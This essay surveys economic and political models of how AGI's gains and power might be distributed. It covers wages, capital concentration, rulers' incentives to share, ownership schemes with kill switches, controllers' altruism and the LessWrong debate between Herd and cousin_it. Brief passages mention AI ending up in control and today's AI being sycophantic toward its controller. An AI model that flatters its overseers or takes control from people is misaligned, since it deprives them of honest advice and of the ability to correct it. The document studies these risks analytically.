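Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more after AGI than before it. If they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it treats capital differently. In Restrepo's model, workers don't depend on other people's capital, so they can take their whole former economy into the zone. But real workers use land, buildings and machines that mostly belong to somebody else. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall to exactly what people could earn with no capital, about a third of what they earned at the start. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other scarce resources limit production. It also concerns total wages, so individual workers could still earn less.

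Some workers could do very well for a time. If computing power is the main constraint on automation, Restrepo expects wages to change gradually as firms find it worthwhile to automate one task after another. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, progress comes in jumps, and people who can do the last tasks that AI has not mastered earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly.

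### How much of the income would go to the top

How much the rich would gain from a lower labour share depends on how much of the capital they own. Suppose the richest 1 per cent hold 35 per cent of all capital and earn 10 per cent of all wages. If the labour share is s, their share of total income is 0.10s + 0.35(1 − s). With a labour share of 60 per cent, they receive 6 per cent of total income as wages and 14 per cent from capital, or 20 per cent altogether. With a labour share of 10 per cent, they receive 1 per cent as wages and 31.5 per cent from capital, or 32.5 per cent.

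Even if wages disappeared, the top 1 per cent would receive 35 per cent of all income, because they own 35 per cent of the capital. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people. Automation would make these people much richer, but most income would not go to a few people unless capital ownership also became far more concentrated.

Trammell and Patel argue that automation would make income more unequal. They use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel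 expect the US figure to rise above 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in ordinary houses, which would benefit little from automation.

Trammell and Patel then expect the gap to keep growing. The rich save a larger share of their income and can invest in young private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. If a rich family earned 12 per cent a year and everyone else earned 10 per cent, the family's wealth would double relative to theirs in about 39 years, even if both reinvested everything. Today new entrepreneurs displace the old rich, but in a fully automated economy, AI systems owned by people who were already rich would do the entrepreneurs' work. They conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

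In a milder version of the argument, the rich keep their share of wealth but do not increase it. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on Astral Codex Ten, considers an earlier essay in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. Which version is right depends on whether small savers can buy into the fastest-growing companies. Alexander also thinks governments would quite likely step in, since voters might have little tolerance for very rich people who live forever and do no work.

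Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent, but doubts that it would reach 100. It could reach 100 if machines replaced people perfectly in every task. Otherwise capital would have to keep growing faster than labour forever, which would require investment always to earn more than it cost. New AI quickly makes old AI obsolete, and Albrecht suggests that leading hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value a year. If savers also wanted a 3 per cent reward for waiting, capital would have to earn 33 per cent a year, however much of it already existed. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that.

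This is a good objection to the claim that the labour share must reach zero, but it makes little difference to how concentrated income is. In the example above, the richest 1 per cent receive 30 per cent of income when the capital share is 80 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if wages disappear. Albrecht's point about taxes matters more in practice. While people still work, a tax on capital that discourages investment also lowers wages, so part of the burden could fall on the workers it is meant to help.

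In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions whether ownership would mean anything in such a world. Trammell and Patel assume that courts keep enforcing property rights and that people, rather than AI systems, own the capital. Mowshowitz thinks AI would probably end up in control, but that if a small group of humans did keep control, they would decide who gets what. He expects most such groups to share something while keeping their power. Such a group might not honour other shareholders' claims, so the economic models could understate how concentrated income would become.

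Mowshowitz also denies that unequal wealth is a problem in itself. He thinks someone with a thousand times their present wealth and no fear of ageing has little reason to mind that somebody else owns a galaxy. He is more concerned that wealth could turn into power.

### If one company earned much of the world's income

The models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh assume competitive markets, in which no AI company can charge much more than its costs. A company with a long lead could charge more, and its owners would receive both the ordinary return on capital and the innovators' surplus that Korinek and Stiglitz describe.

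Suppose the labour share is 10 per cent, one AI company's profits make up 50 per cent of world income, and other capital earns the remaining 40 per cent. Twenty insiders own 30 per cent of the company, so they receive 15 per cent of world income, or about 60 million times the average income each. If the richest 1 per cent also hold 35 per cent of all the other capital, including the rest of the company's shares, that group receives about 42 per cent of world income in total.

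| Labour share | AI company's profits | Part of the company owned by insiders | Twenty insiders' share of world income | Richest 1%, including insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | None | None | 20% |
| 10% | None | None | None | 32.5% |
| 10% | 50% of world income | 30% | 15% | 42.25% |
| 10% | 50% of world income | 60% | 30% | 52% |

Here the insiders' income depends on the company's profits and their stake in it. Doubling their stake would double their share of world income, while a further fall in wages would help them only if the money went to their company. No company today accounts for even 1 per cent of world output, so profits of 50 per cent of world income assume an extraordinary lead. If profits were 5 per cent, insiders with a 30 per cent stake would receive 1.5 per cent of world income. That would still be a huge fortune for twenty people, but other people would receive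 nearly all of the world's income.

### What could spread the gains

Competition usually prevents innovators from keeping most of the value they create. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that US innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the social value of their innovations. Rivals copied the innovations, prices fell, and most of the benefit went to buyers. If AI doubled world output and its developer kept 2.2 per cent of the increase, the developer would earn 1.1 per cent of the new total. Insiders with a 30 per cent stake would get about 0.3 per cent of world income, instead of the 15 per cent in the example.

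Competition does much less for people who live on their wages. Rival companies selling cheap AI could replace workers just as thoroughly as a single company could, and the gains would go partly to the owners of whatever AI made more valuable. Trammell and Patel give the example of railways, which enriched their owners less than the people who could now ship goods cheaply. Lower prices would help anyone with money to spend, but Mowshowitz points out that somebody with no wage or capital would still starve without support.

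If one company led by a wide margin, Nordhaus's figure would be a poor guide, because it comes from an economy in which rivals could usually imitate an innovation eventually. The leader could keep its prices high. It could also refuse to sell its best AI and use it to take over other industries, keeping the savings as profit. Competition would protect buyers again only if rivals caught up, which depends partly on whether AI is a natural monopoly.

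Ordinary savers would share in the leading company's profits, however far ahead it was, if they owned its shares through pensions and investment funds. But most people own very little. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, while the poorer half hold 1 per cent. About 42 per cent of Americans own no shares. Wider ownership could make a large difference, because a fund that held a tenth of the company would be entitled to a tenth of whatever it paid out. This would work only while courts could make the company pay and shareholders could stop insiders from keeping the profits inside it.

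Scarce land and energy would limit a leading company too, since it would have to buy them, but this helps landowners rather than workers. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if production depends on a resource in fixed supply, its owners eventually absorb the gains and real wages fall. Korinek and Suh extend their business-as-usual scenario to include a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years and later fall to the level of the return on capital, even though some tasks always remain for people. For now the constraint seems weak, because natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income. A tax on land could spread the gains, and land can't be moved abroad to avoid it, but a company that had bought most of the scarce sites and energy supplies would collect their income itself.

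People may also want other people to do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Restrepo is less hopeful. He questions whether a patient would insist on a human therapist over a tireless AI that matched the best therapists in the world, and in his model the cost of the AI still caps the therapist's pay. Trammell and Patel think the outcome depends on whether customers would spend much more on human services as machine services became plentiful, and a mild preference for humans would not be enough.

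People could still prefer human teachers, musicians and carers even if one company dominated AI. But if most people had little income, demand for their work would come mainly from governments and the company's owners. Twenty people with 15 per cent of world income could employ hundreds of millions of others, but they would decide whether to do so.

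## Political models: what rulers share when they no longer need the population

A ruler who cared nothing for other people might still share with them out of self-interest. Political economists have given three main reasons why sharing has usually benefited rulers: safe and healthy people produce more for the ruler to tax, a ruler needs loyal supporters, and people who get nothing may revolt. AI that did the work, the policing and the fighting would weaken all three reasons.

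### A bandit who settles down

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A bandit passing through takes everything, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit", who taxes the same people every year, collects more in the long run by leaving them enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and paying for public goods, such as order and roads, that raise the income he taxes.

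A ruler who receives a third of any increase in national income keeps spending on public goods until the last dollar raises national income by three dollars, because he gets back only one of the three. He stops there even though the country would gain from further spending.

Suppose a ruler takes half of output and pays for public goods out of that half. Output is 20√G, where G is spending on public goods. The ruler keeps 10√G − G, which is largest when G is 25. The country as a whole does best when G is 100, which maximises 20√G − G. The ruler therefore spends a quarter of the ideal amount, but people still keep 50 units of income even though the ruler does not care about them.

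Now suppose AI produces most output without the public's help, and only 2√G still depends on public goods. The ruler's gain from spending is then √G − G, which is largest when G is 0.25.

| Output that depends on the public | Who chooses G | Spending on public goods (G) | Output from the public | Left to the public after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20√G | The ruler | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| 20√G | Best for the country | 100 | 200 | 100 |
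| 2√G | The ruler | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2√G | Best for the country | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The ruler's spending and the public's income both fall by 99 per cent, however much the AI produces. If the AI earned the ruler 1,000 units a year, restoring public goods to their old level would cost about 20 units, or 2 per cent of that income, but a purely selfish ruler would not do it.

This calculation counts public goods only as a way to raise output, so the best level for the country also falls, from 100 to 1. People would still want hospitals even if their health no longer affected production. The ruler would probably maintain some public goods, since data centres need order and electricity, but schools would be harder to justify. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but a ruler who no longer needed the population would have little reason to look after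 it in this way.

Automated soldiers and police would change Olson's model less than automated workers would, because the ruler in it already has a monopoly on force. They could even make confiscation less likely. Olson warns that an autocrat who expects to lose power soon will seize any asset worth more than the tax it would yield during the rest of his rule. If AI made a ruler's position secure, he would be less tempted to do this, but the benefit would go mainly to people who owned productive assets.

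A democratic majority has an extra reason to spend on public goods and keep taxes down, because its members also earn income in the market. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, prove that such a majority always redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would. In the example above, a majority that controlled the taxes and earned three-fifths of what was left after tax would receive 80 per cent of any extra output and spend 64 on public goods instead of 25.

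The majority would lose this reason for restraint if wages disappeared and it owned little capital. It would want to tax the owners of AI as heavily as an autocrat would, up to the point where higher rates brought in less money. People without wages would benefit as long as they still controlled taxes, but the owners would have a much stronger reason to take that control away.

### Supporters whom the ruler has to pay

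Olson treats the ruler as someone who can tax a whole country alone, but real rulers have needed generals, officials and party bosses. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues developed, focuses on these people. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power.

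A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as opportunities for corruption, or with public goods that everyone enjoys. Which works better depends on the coalition's size. A billion dollars gives 100 supporters $10 million each, but it gives 10 million supporters only $100 each. A leader with a large coalition therefore does better by spending the money on public goods, which also benefit people outside the coalition.

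The sizes of the coalition and the selectorate also affect loyalty. A rival can promise supporters a large payment for changing sides, but cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards. If the rival will need only 100 people from a selectorate of a million, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a permanent place. Supporters with such poor prospects under a rival will stay loyal for smaller payments, so a leader would like a small coalition and a large selectorate.

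Members of the coalition usually resist attempts to shrink it, since none of them can be sure of keeping their place. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, describe how Saddam Hussein shrank his in July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq. He called the country's leading officials to a meeting, announced a plot that was probably fictional, and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one by one. Armed guards led them away, and the officials who remained cheered him. Of the 68, 22 were later executed.

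Saddam still depended on the guards. Automated guards and officials would make such a purge safer, and the theory predicts that a ruler would then reward a handful of insiders lavishly and provide very few public goods. The coalition might never disappear, because a controller might still need the engineers who could change the AI's instructions or the foreign companies that supplied its chips. If twenty people controlled AGI together, they would also need one another's support, but none of these dependencies would give them a reason to share with anyone else.

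Established democracies have some protection. In a talk published by Harvard Growth Lab as *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita explains that members of a small coalition gain if it shrinks and they remain in it, because they divide the private rewards among fewer people. Above a certain size, members gain more if the coalition grows, because the leader then has to spend more of the revenue on them, so they have good reason to defend democracy. But their defence works because a leader who loses their support loses office, and AI could let a leader stay in office without it.

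AI would also change where a government's money comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write revenue as R + Nrf(g), where N is the number of taxpayers, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each taxpayer produces when the government provides public goods g. R is income that requires little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid. Income from AI would belong in R.

A leader who fears a revolt can buy people off with more public goods, or can restrict the public goods that help people organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Restrictions damage the economy, which hurts a leader who relies on taxes much more than one who relies on free income (R). Leaders with small coalitions and plenty of free income therefore tend to choose repression. Oil and aid had roughly this effect in the countries that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied.

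Free income also makes revolt more attractive, because a democratic government would share it more widely. In one numerical illustration, leaders face a serious threat of revolt only when their coalition has between 39 and 662 members. Below that range people are too restricted to organise, and above it they are fairly content. Within the range, leaders respond with repression if the coalition has up to 494 members and with concessions if it is larger. These numbers come from assumed values, but in the simulations more free income usually widens the range and raises the coalition size at which leaders start to make concessions. On this theory, a government that lived on AI income would face more discontent and be more likely to respond with force.

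### Concessions to prevent a revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution led rich elites in the nineteenth century to give the vote to people who would use it to tax them. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, after two decades of riots, he told parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow."

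In their model, the poor can seize the country's wealth, but part of it is destroyed in the process. Suppose 90 poor people earn 1 unit a year each and 10 rich people earn 21 each, so total income is 300. If a revolution destroyed 40 per cent of this, the poor would share the remaining 180 and have 2 units each. To prevent them from gaining by revolution, the rich would have to give each poor person about 1 unit a year.

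However, the poor have no reason to trust a promise from the rich to keep paying them. The poor can organise a revolution only at certain moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and the rich can stop paying as soon as the moment passes. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it lets them set taxes in future years. After Britain's reforms, taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927.

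Surprisingly, the model implies that the elite can keep the vote to itself if the poor are organised well enough to threaten revolution often. The poor then believe the elite's promise of future payments, because everyone knows the threat will soon return. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. They later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction.

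When revolution cannot succeed, the elite in the model pays the population nothing and keeps the vote to itself. AI police and soldiers that could defeat any uprising would make this situation permanent.

Automating work would have the opposite effect, at least for a while. Suppose AI raised the incomes of the ten rich people tenfold and left the poor where they were. Total income would be 2,190, and the poor would gain from a revolution even if it destroyed 95 per cent of that. A controller would therefore be in most danger after automating the workforce but before automating the police. Selfish controllers might share generously during this period and stop once their defences were ready. They could also avoid the danger by automating the police first, or by making the AI obey only them, so that rebels who captured it could not use it.

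The theory also depends on the vote being hard to take back. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot withdraw it, because excluding people is difficult once they have formed political parties. But their own history includes the counterexample of France, which introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Much of the difficulty of withdrawing the vote comes from the resistance it provokes, and AI could make resistance much easier to suppress.

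How worrying this is depends on whether fear of revolution explains democracy. There is some evidence beyond Britain that it does. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. But it also acknowledges that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add that Acemoglu and Robinson omit an option rulers often use, which is to buy off some of the poor and leave the rest with nothing.

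Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations for why elites extended the vote. The elite's values may have changed, rival factions within it may have wanted new voters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but regard the threat of revolution as the main factor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. A ruler who believes that people have a right to vote could keep letting them vote even without that threat. So the more that changed values explain the spread of democracy, the less AI would undermine it.

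### Whether anyone has to intend it

Two arguments published in 2025 apply this reasoning to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. Coffee reaches the shops because workers want wages and customers have wages to spend. Nobody designed the protection that this dependence gives people, and it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

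Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the other argument the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to neglect their people. Like 80,000 Hours, they expect governments funded by taxes from AI companies to lose their selfish reason for investing in people. They extend the argument to companies, which would no longer need to attract staff with good pay.

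The two arguments share a mechanism but differ on who is in charge. In the intelligence curse, powerful people remain in control for at least some time and choose to stop investing in everyone else. They benefit from this choice, though they need not wish anyone harm. Kulveit and colleagues think the same thing can happen without anyone choosing it. A company hands more decisions to AI because its competitors have done so, and a government does the same because it fears a foreign rival. Those who hold back lose ground. Eventually even executives and ministers may have little influence, because they can no longer follow what the AI is doing.

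This difference affects what a well-meaning controller could achieve. Better people or firmer rules could help if the danger comes from the choices of a few people, but if it comes from competition, a generous government might fall behind. Drago and Laine also see some danger from competition, since a country that taxed its AI companies to support the population might lose out to one that did not. A controller with no serious rivals would be free of this pressure and could be as generous or as stingy as they liked. Extreme concentration would thus remove one cause of neglect, but the population's share would depend entirely on the controller's wishes.

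Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the most obvious remedy, supporting people with taxes on AI, would solve the economic problem by giving the state more power over its citizens. Lower crime and better public services might at first leave people with little reason to object.

Their scenario requires AI to keep improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such accounts, identifies this as a shared assumption. A severe slump or a political backlash could interrupt that improvement and give people time to respond, though so far AI has improved quickly.

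### The people whom rich countries already support

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to groups whose labour has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. Governments would spend very little on the elderly if they helped only people who were useful to them. Trammell and Ho think the argument that rulers have little incentive to support people they don't need may be too fatalistic, since such payments could continue indefinitely.

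They also suggest how this could work among selfish people. A rich person who cheats on taxes today faces a legal system that other taxpayers pay for. Each taxpayer keeps paying because the others would punish anyone who stopped. Such an arrangement can support people who contribute nothing, as long as enough of the powerful expect it to continue.

The elderly are a weaker example than they first appear, because they vote in large numbers, many of them paid into the system for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. Severely disabled people are better evidence, because they are a much smaller group and many of them have never worked. But both groups receive this support in countries where politicians need votes and no single person can cancel a pension. The payments show that a democracy need not abandon people when their labour loses its value, but they are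 much weaker evidence of what a ruler who could ignore elections would do. The argument from mutual punishment also fails if one controller is too strong for the others to punish.

Much therefore depends on whether today's democracies survive the arrival of AGI. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, expects them to continue for at least a while after the economic reasons for them have gone. He suggests that the US government should check what AI companies tell their models to do when the company and the government disagree. A polite letter from the White House might be enough to get those instructions changed now, and voters could later tax the owners of AI in the ordinary way. Like nationalisation, this approach would protect people from abuse of power by a company, though not by a president.

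### How much control citizens would have

Trammell and Ho order proposals for sharing the gains from AGI by how much control each gives people over the machines that produce the income. People who receive cash payments have that income only as long as someone keeps paying, whereas people who control part of the capital have bargaining power. The test for each proposal is what a controller who doesn't want to share would have to do to end it.

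| Scheme | What citizens would have | How a controller could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of AI | Stop giving |
| Universal basic income | A regular cash payment from the government | Stop the payments, or refuse to pay the taxes that fund them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A share of the dividends from companies that the state partly owns | Take over the fund, or make the companies withhold dividends |
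| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names | Withhold dividends, issue new shares to insiders, or ignore the owners' rights |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can shut down or destroy some of the equipment | Disable the devices, or build new equipment without them |

Philanthropy could in theory last even among selfish owners, if they all refused to cooperate with anyone who stopped giving. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes to rely on this arrangement, because any shock or new bargain among the rich could end it. With a single controller, nobody could enforce it.

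A basic income would protect people well from a company unwilling to share the benefits of AGI, as long as the government could still tax that company. It would offer little protection if the government itself were unwilling to share, because people without jobs cannot strike. Even if the controller never cancelled the payment, the amount could stay fixed while the economy grew, shrinking to almost nothing as a share of total income.

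A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns. Alaska's pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to fund public services. Because the state holds shares, it receives dividends wherever a company does business, so the company could not escape this by moving abroad, as it might escape a tax. The state can also vote on how the company is run, and a democratically run fund could do this more effectively than millions of small shareholders, who would find it hard to act together. But a fund puts a great deal of wealth under the control of one government, and a ruler who captured that government would also control the fund.

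Basic capital would pay citizens without going through the government. To end the payments, a ruler would have to take shares from millions of people instead of cutting one budget item, and could hardly do so unnoticed. However, courts would still have to enforce ownership of the shares. If the shares carried no votes, or if insiders held extra votes as they do at Meta, citizens would own much of the company without being able to direct it. Ownership may also become less valuable as a source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

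Trammell and Ho give three reasons for governments to hand out shares directly rather than leave people to buy them with their basic income. First, people might save too little because they are used to relying on wages and a friendly state. Second, large funds can make investments that small savers cannot. Third, widespread share ownership would protect everyone from domination by the richest, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect even neighbours who had no guns. Anyone who sold their shares would weaken this protection for everyone else, so a scheme might have to restrict sales.

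Kill switches would go further by giving citizens physical control over some of the machines. Trammell and Ho present them as an extreme case to illustrate the principle, and they acknowledge the immense risks of building means of destruction into important infrastructure. The switches would restore something like the power to strike. Workers can stop production by walking out, without a court's permission, and citizens with working switches could stop it even after the courts had stopped protecting them.

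This is the only one of the five schemes that could work directly against a controller who ignored the law, but it would be hard to maintain. A controller with superintelligent AI might find a way to disable the switches, and hackers or terrorists might find a way to use them. Owners might also hesitate to destroy the source of their income. Even switches that worked perfectly would give citizens less leverage as the economy grew. If they covered half of all machines, and the controller doubled the other half every year without adding switches, they would cover only about 3 per cent after five years. Citizens would have to insist on switches in new machines as well, while they still had the power to do so.

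## What controllers with different motives would do with the benefits

If people lost all leverage over a controller, they would get whatever the controller chose to give them. A simple model shows how that choice depends on what the controller wants.

### A model of giving

The altruism weight, a, measures how much a controller values other people's welfare relative to their own aims, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the controller divides the world's yearly output between their own aims and everyone else, and each doubling of resources adds the same value on either side. The controller then chooses the division that maximises

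(1 − a) × ln(own resources) + a × ln(others' resources).

At the best division, moving a dollar in either direction gains nothing, so (1 − a) ÷ own resources must equal a ÷ others' resources. The two are equal when other people receive a share a of the resources.

The world now produces roughly $100 trillion a year. A controller who controlled all of it and had an altruism weight of 1 per cent would give away $1 trillion, or $125 for each of 8 billion people. If AI raised output to $10,000 trillion, the same controller would give away $100 trillion, or $12,500 each, which is about today's average output per person.

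*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on people abroad, their wealth would have to double 16 times before that 1 per cent came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. If it doubled every six months, this would take eight years.

There is some reason to think people give a fixed share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that people who learn that some charities do far more good per dollar rarely start giving a larger share of their income. But the model doesn't specify who counts as "others". If a controller also cared about animals or digital minds, and divided the $100 trillion equally among 80 billion beings, each would get $1,250.

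### How the share can fall to nothing

A controller with an altruism weight of zero gives nothing, however large the economy becomes. Controllers who care about other people can also give nothing, depending on how quickly their own wants are satisfied.

A satiable preference is a want that a limited amount of resources nearly satisfies. A controller who had no use for more than $1 trillion a year, and cared about others even slightly, would give away the other $9,999 trillion, or about $1.25 million per person. Linear wants are the opposite extreme, because the last dollar is worth as much as the first. Suppose the controller's wants are linear both for their own aims and for other people's welfare, and they give other people's welfare a weight of a. Each dollar kept then adds 1 − a and each dollar given away adds a, so the controller keeps everything unless a is more than a half, and would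 give nothing even with a weight of 49 per cent.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people might want some things without limit, such as thousands more years of bliss, more copies of themselves, more shrines to their own image, or more galaxies to own as collector's items. Nobody can buy these things today, so nobody knows how common such wants would be. Very rich people would satisfy their other wants first and spend most of what remained on the wants that diminished most slowly as they were met. Great wealth would make a controller generous if those wants were altruistic, but not if they were for things like shrines.

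A controller might also want to stay ahead of other people. The model can include this motive as a weight, s, on the ratio of the controller's resources to everyone else's. Other people's share then falls from a to a − s. With an altruism weight of 1 per cent and a status weight of 0.5 per cent, they get $6,250 each. If the status weight is 1 per cent or more, they get nothing, and above 1 per cent the controller gains by making them poorer. Growth does not help them, because the controller's status depends on the ratio rather than the amount.

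| Controller's wants | Altruism weight | Others receive, per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same value | 1% | $12,500 |
| The same, plus a status weight of 0.5% | 1% | $6,250 |
| The same, plus a status weight of 1% | 1% | Nothing |
| Each doubling adds the same value | 0 | Nothing |
| Linear | 49% | Nothing |
| Satisfied by $1 trillion a year | Anything above 0 | About $1.25 million |

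The table assumes output of $10,000 trillion. Small differences in the controllers' motives matter more here than a hundredfold increase in output, and nobody can measure those differences in advance.

Forethought shows that a population can be generous even if none of its members would be alone. In its example, there is $100 trillion to spend. People want some basic goods for themselves, unlimited copies of themselves, and, very slightly, something everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Each person values a dollar spent on copies 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

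A dictator with these wants spends $400 on basic goods, the rest of the $100 trillion on copies, and nothing on the shared good. If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, they also give nothing to the shared good. But unlike the dictator, they have others to make an agreement with. If they agree to act together, everyone else matches each dollar a person contributes, for a total of $10 billion. Everyone then spends $100 on basic goods and $9,900 on the shared good, which receives $99 trillion.

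Dividing power among more people does not always increase giving. Suppose no one wants more than $1 million a year for themselves, and annual output is $10,000 trillion. A single controller would have almost all of it left for shared purposes. If 8 billion people owned it equally, they would have only $2,000 trillion left for those purposes, though each of them would already have $1 million.

### Controllers with a doctrine

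An ideological controller might give away far more than 1 per cent, or give some people nothing. A strict egalitarian could divide everything equally. A controller who believed that unbelievers deserved poverty would leave them poor however rich the world became. Such a controller's altruism weight depends on who the other person is and how they live.

Abundance may soften selfish controllers, because people who already have plenty gain less from taking other people's money. It doesn't soften controllers who want to enforce a doctrine. Someone who wants everyone to follow one religion will be unsatisfied as long as anyone refuses, and can use more resources to pursue the last refusers. The doctrine could also determine how the controller used the rest of their resources. Forethought mentions people who might want to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be harmful, or to leave large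 regions of space as nature reserves, which would benefit nobody.

A ruler who controls the benefits of AGI might use them to make life more pleasant for people who behave better, by the ruler's own definition of better. A ruler who thought of this as an incentive rather than a demand could force a whole population to conform and still believe they were being kind.

### Controllers who want others to suffer

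A malevolent controller would want other people to be worse off. A selfish controller with no use for people might let them starve, but a sadistic one would have a reason to keep them alive, which is to make them suffer. Greater wealth would make this worse, because causing suffering would cost the controller almost nothing.

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes malevolence with four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, narcissistic people overestimate their own importance and crave admiration, psychopathic people lack empathy and guilt, and sadistic people enjoy causing pain. Everyone has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who score very high, and they cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples.

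Their worst case is a sadistic dictator who controls aligned AGI and the technology to copy a mind into a computer. The dictator would not die, and nobody would be left to restrain them. Intent alignment increases this danger because a sadist needs AI that does what it is told.

A controller can be both malevolent and ideological. Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link the Dark Tetrad traits to political extremism and support for political violence. They concede that the evidence connecting malevolent leaders to long-term risks is fairly weak. Journalists and historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or ideology may explain some atrocities better than malevolence does.

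### Would secure power make a ruler better?

In 2026 Seth Herd and a writer known as cousin_it debated this question on LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, revising them to answer each other's arguments, and published them when both were ready to stop. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence yet, or that it followed human morality instead of a particular person's orders, but they disagree about what would happen if it obeyed one person or a few.

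Herd believes most people are basically good, meaning that they wish others well more than ill. He blames much of the cruelty of past rulers on competition and fear, since a ruler who lost power could also lose their life and family. He blames much of the rest on ignorance, because advisers told rulers what they wanted to hear. A controller with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and could always get the truth. Herd therefore expects that "secure power probably purifies", making an ordinary, mildly kind person kinder over decades or centuries.

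This argument depends on the AI being an honest adviser. Herd accepts that a controller could order the AI to flatter them, but they would remember giving the order, so this would be harder than ordinary self-deception. The controller would also hear people call them a tyrant and could ask the AI whether the accusation had merit.

Herd puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99 per cent, and the chance of very bad ones at 1–10 per cent. He defines a good outcome, roughly, as a future that the people living in it would approve of, as would most thoughtful people today. These figures are personal guesses, and Herd says he has spent limited time on the question and found almost no other close analysis of it.

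cousin_it thinks that how badly rulers treat people depends mostly on how much more powerful they are. A controller who did not need people might simply push them aside. Even one who liked to have happy creatures around could create new ones that were more pleasing than humans. cousin_it also doubts that the honest adviser would ever exist, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose an AI that never questioned them. Such an AI would let the ruler drift into a private world in which other people seemed less important, or less real.

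cousin_it has the better argument about the adviser, because an intent-aligned AI is as honest as its controller wants it to be. A person who came to power by secretly training AI to be loyal to them would have chosen the adviser's character before needing any advice. Herd also assumes that the AI is honest by default when he argues that flattery has to be requested, yet he acknowledges that today's AI is highly sycophantic. He expects this to improve because an AI that couldn't tell truth from flattery would be bad at strategy, but an AI that can tell the difference could still flatter its controller.

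#### The readers' objections

One reader objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something has gone wrong in their lives, but a controller could always find another distraction instead. The reader compared the controller to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces difficulty only when they ask for it. Such a child would be unlikely to become the best version of themselves. Herd seems to assume that the controller will sooner or later ask the AI to help them become wiser, but they could just as easily ask first for some strange change to their own mind and then never want to become wiser.

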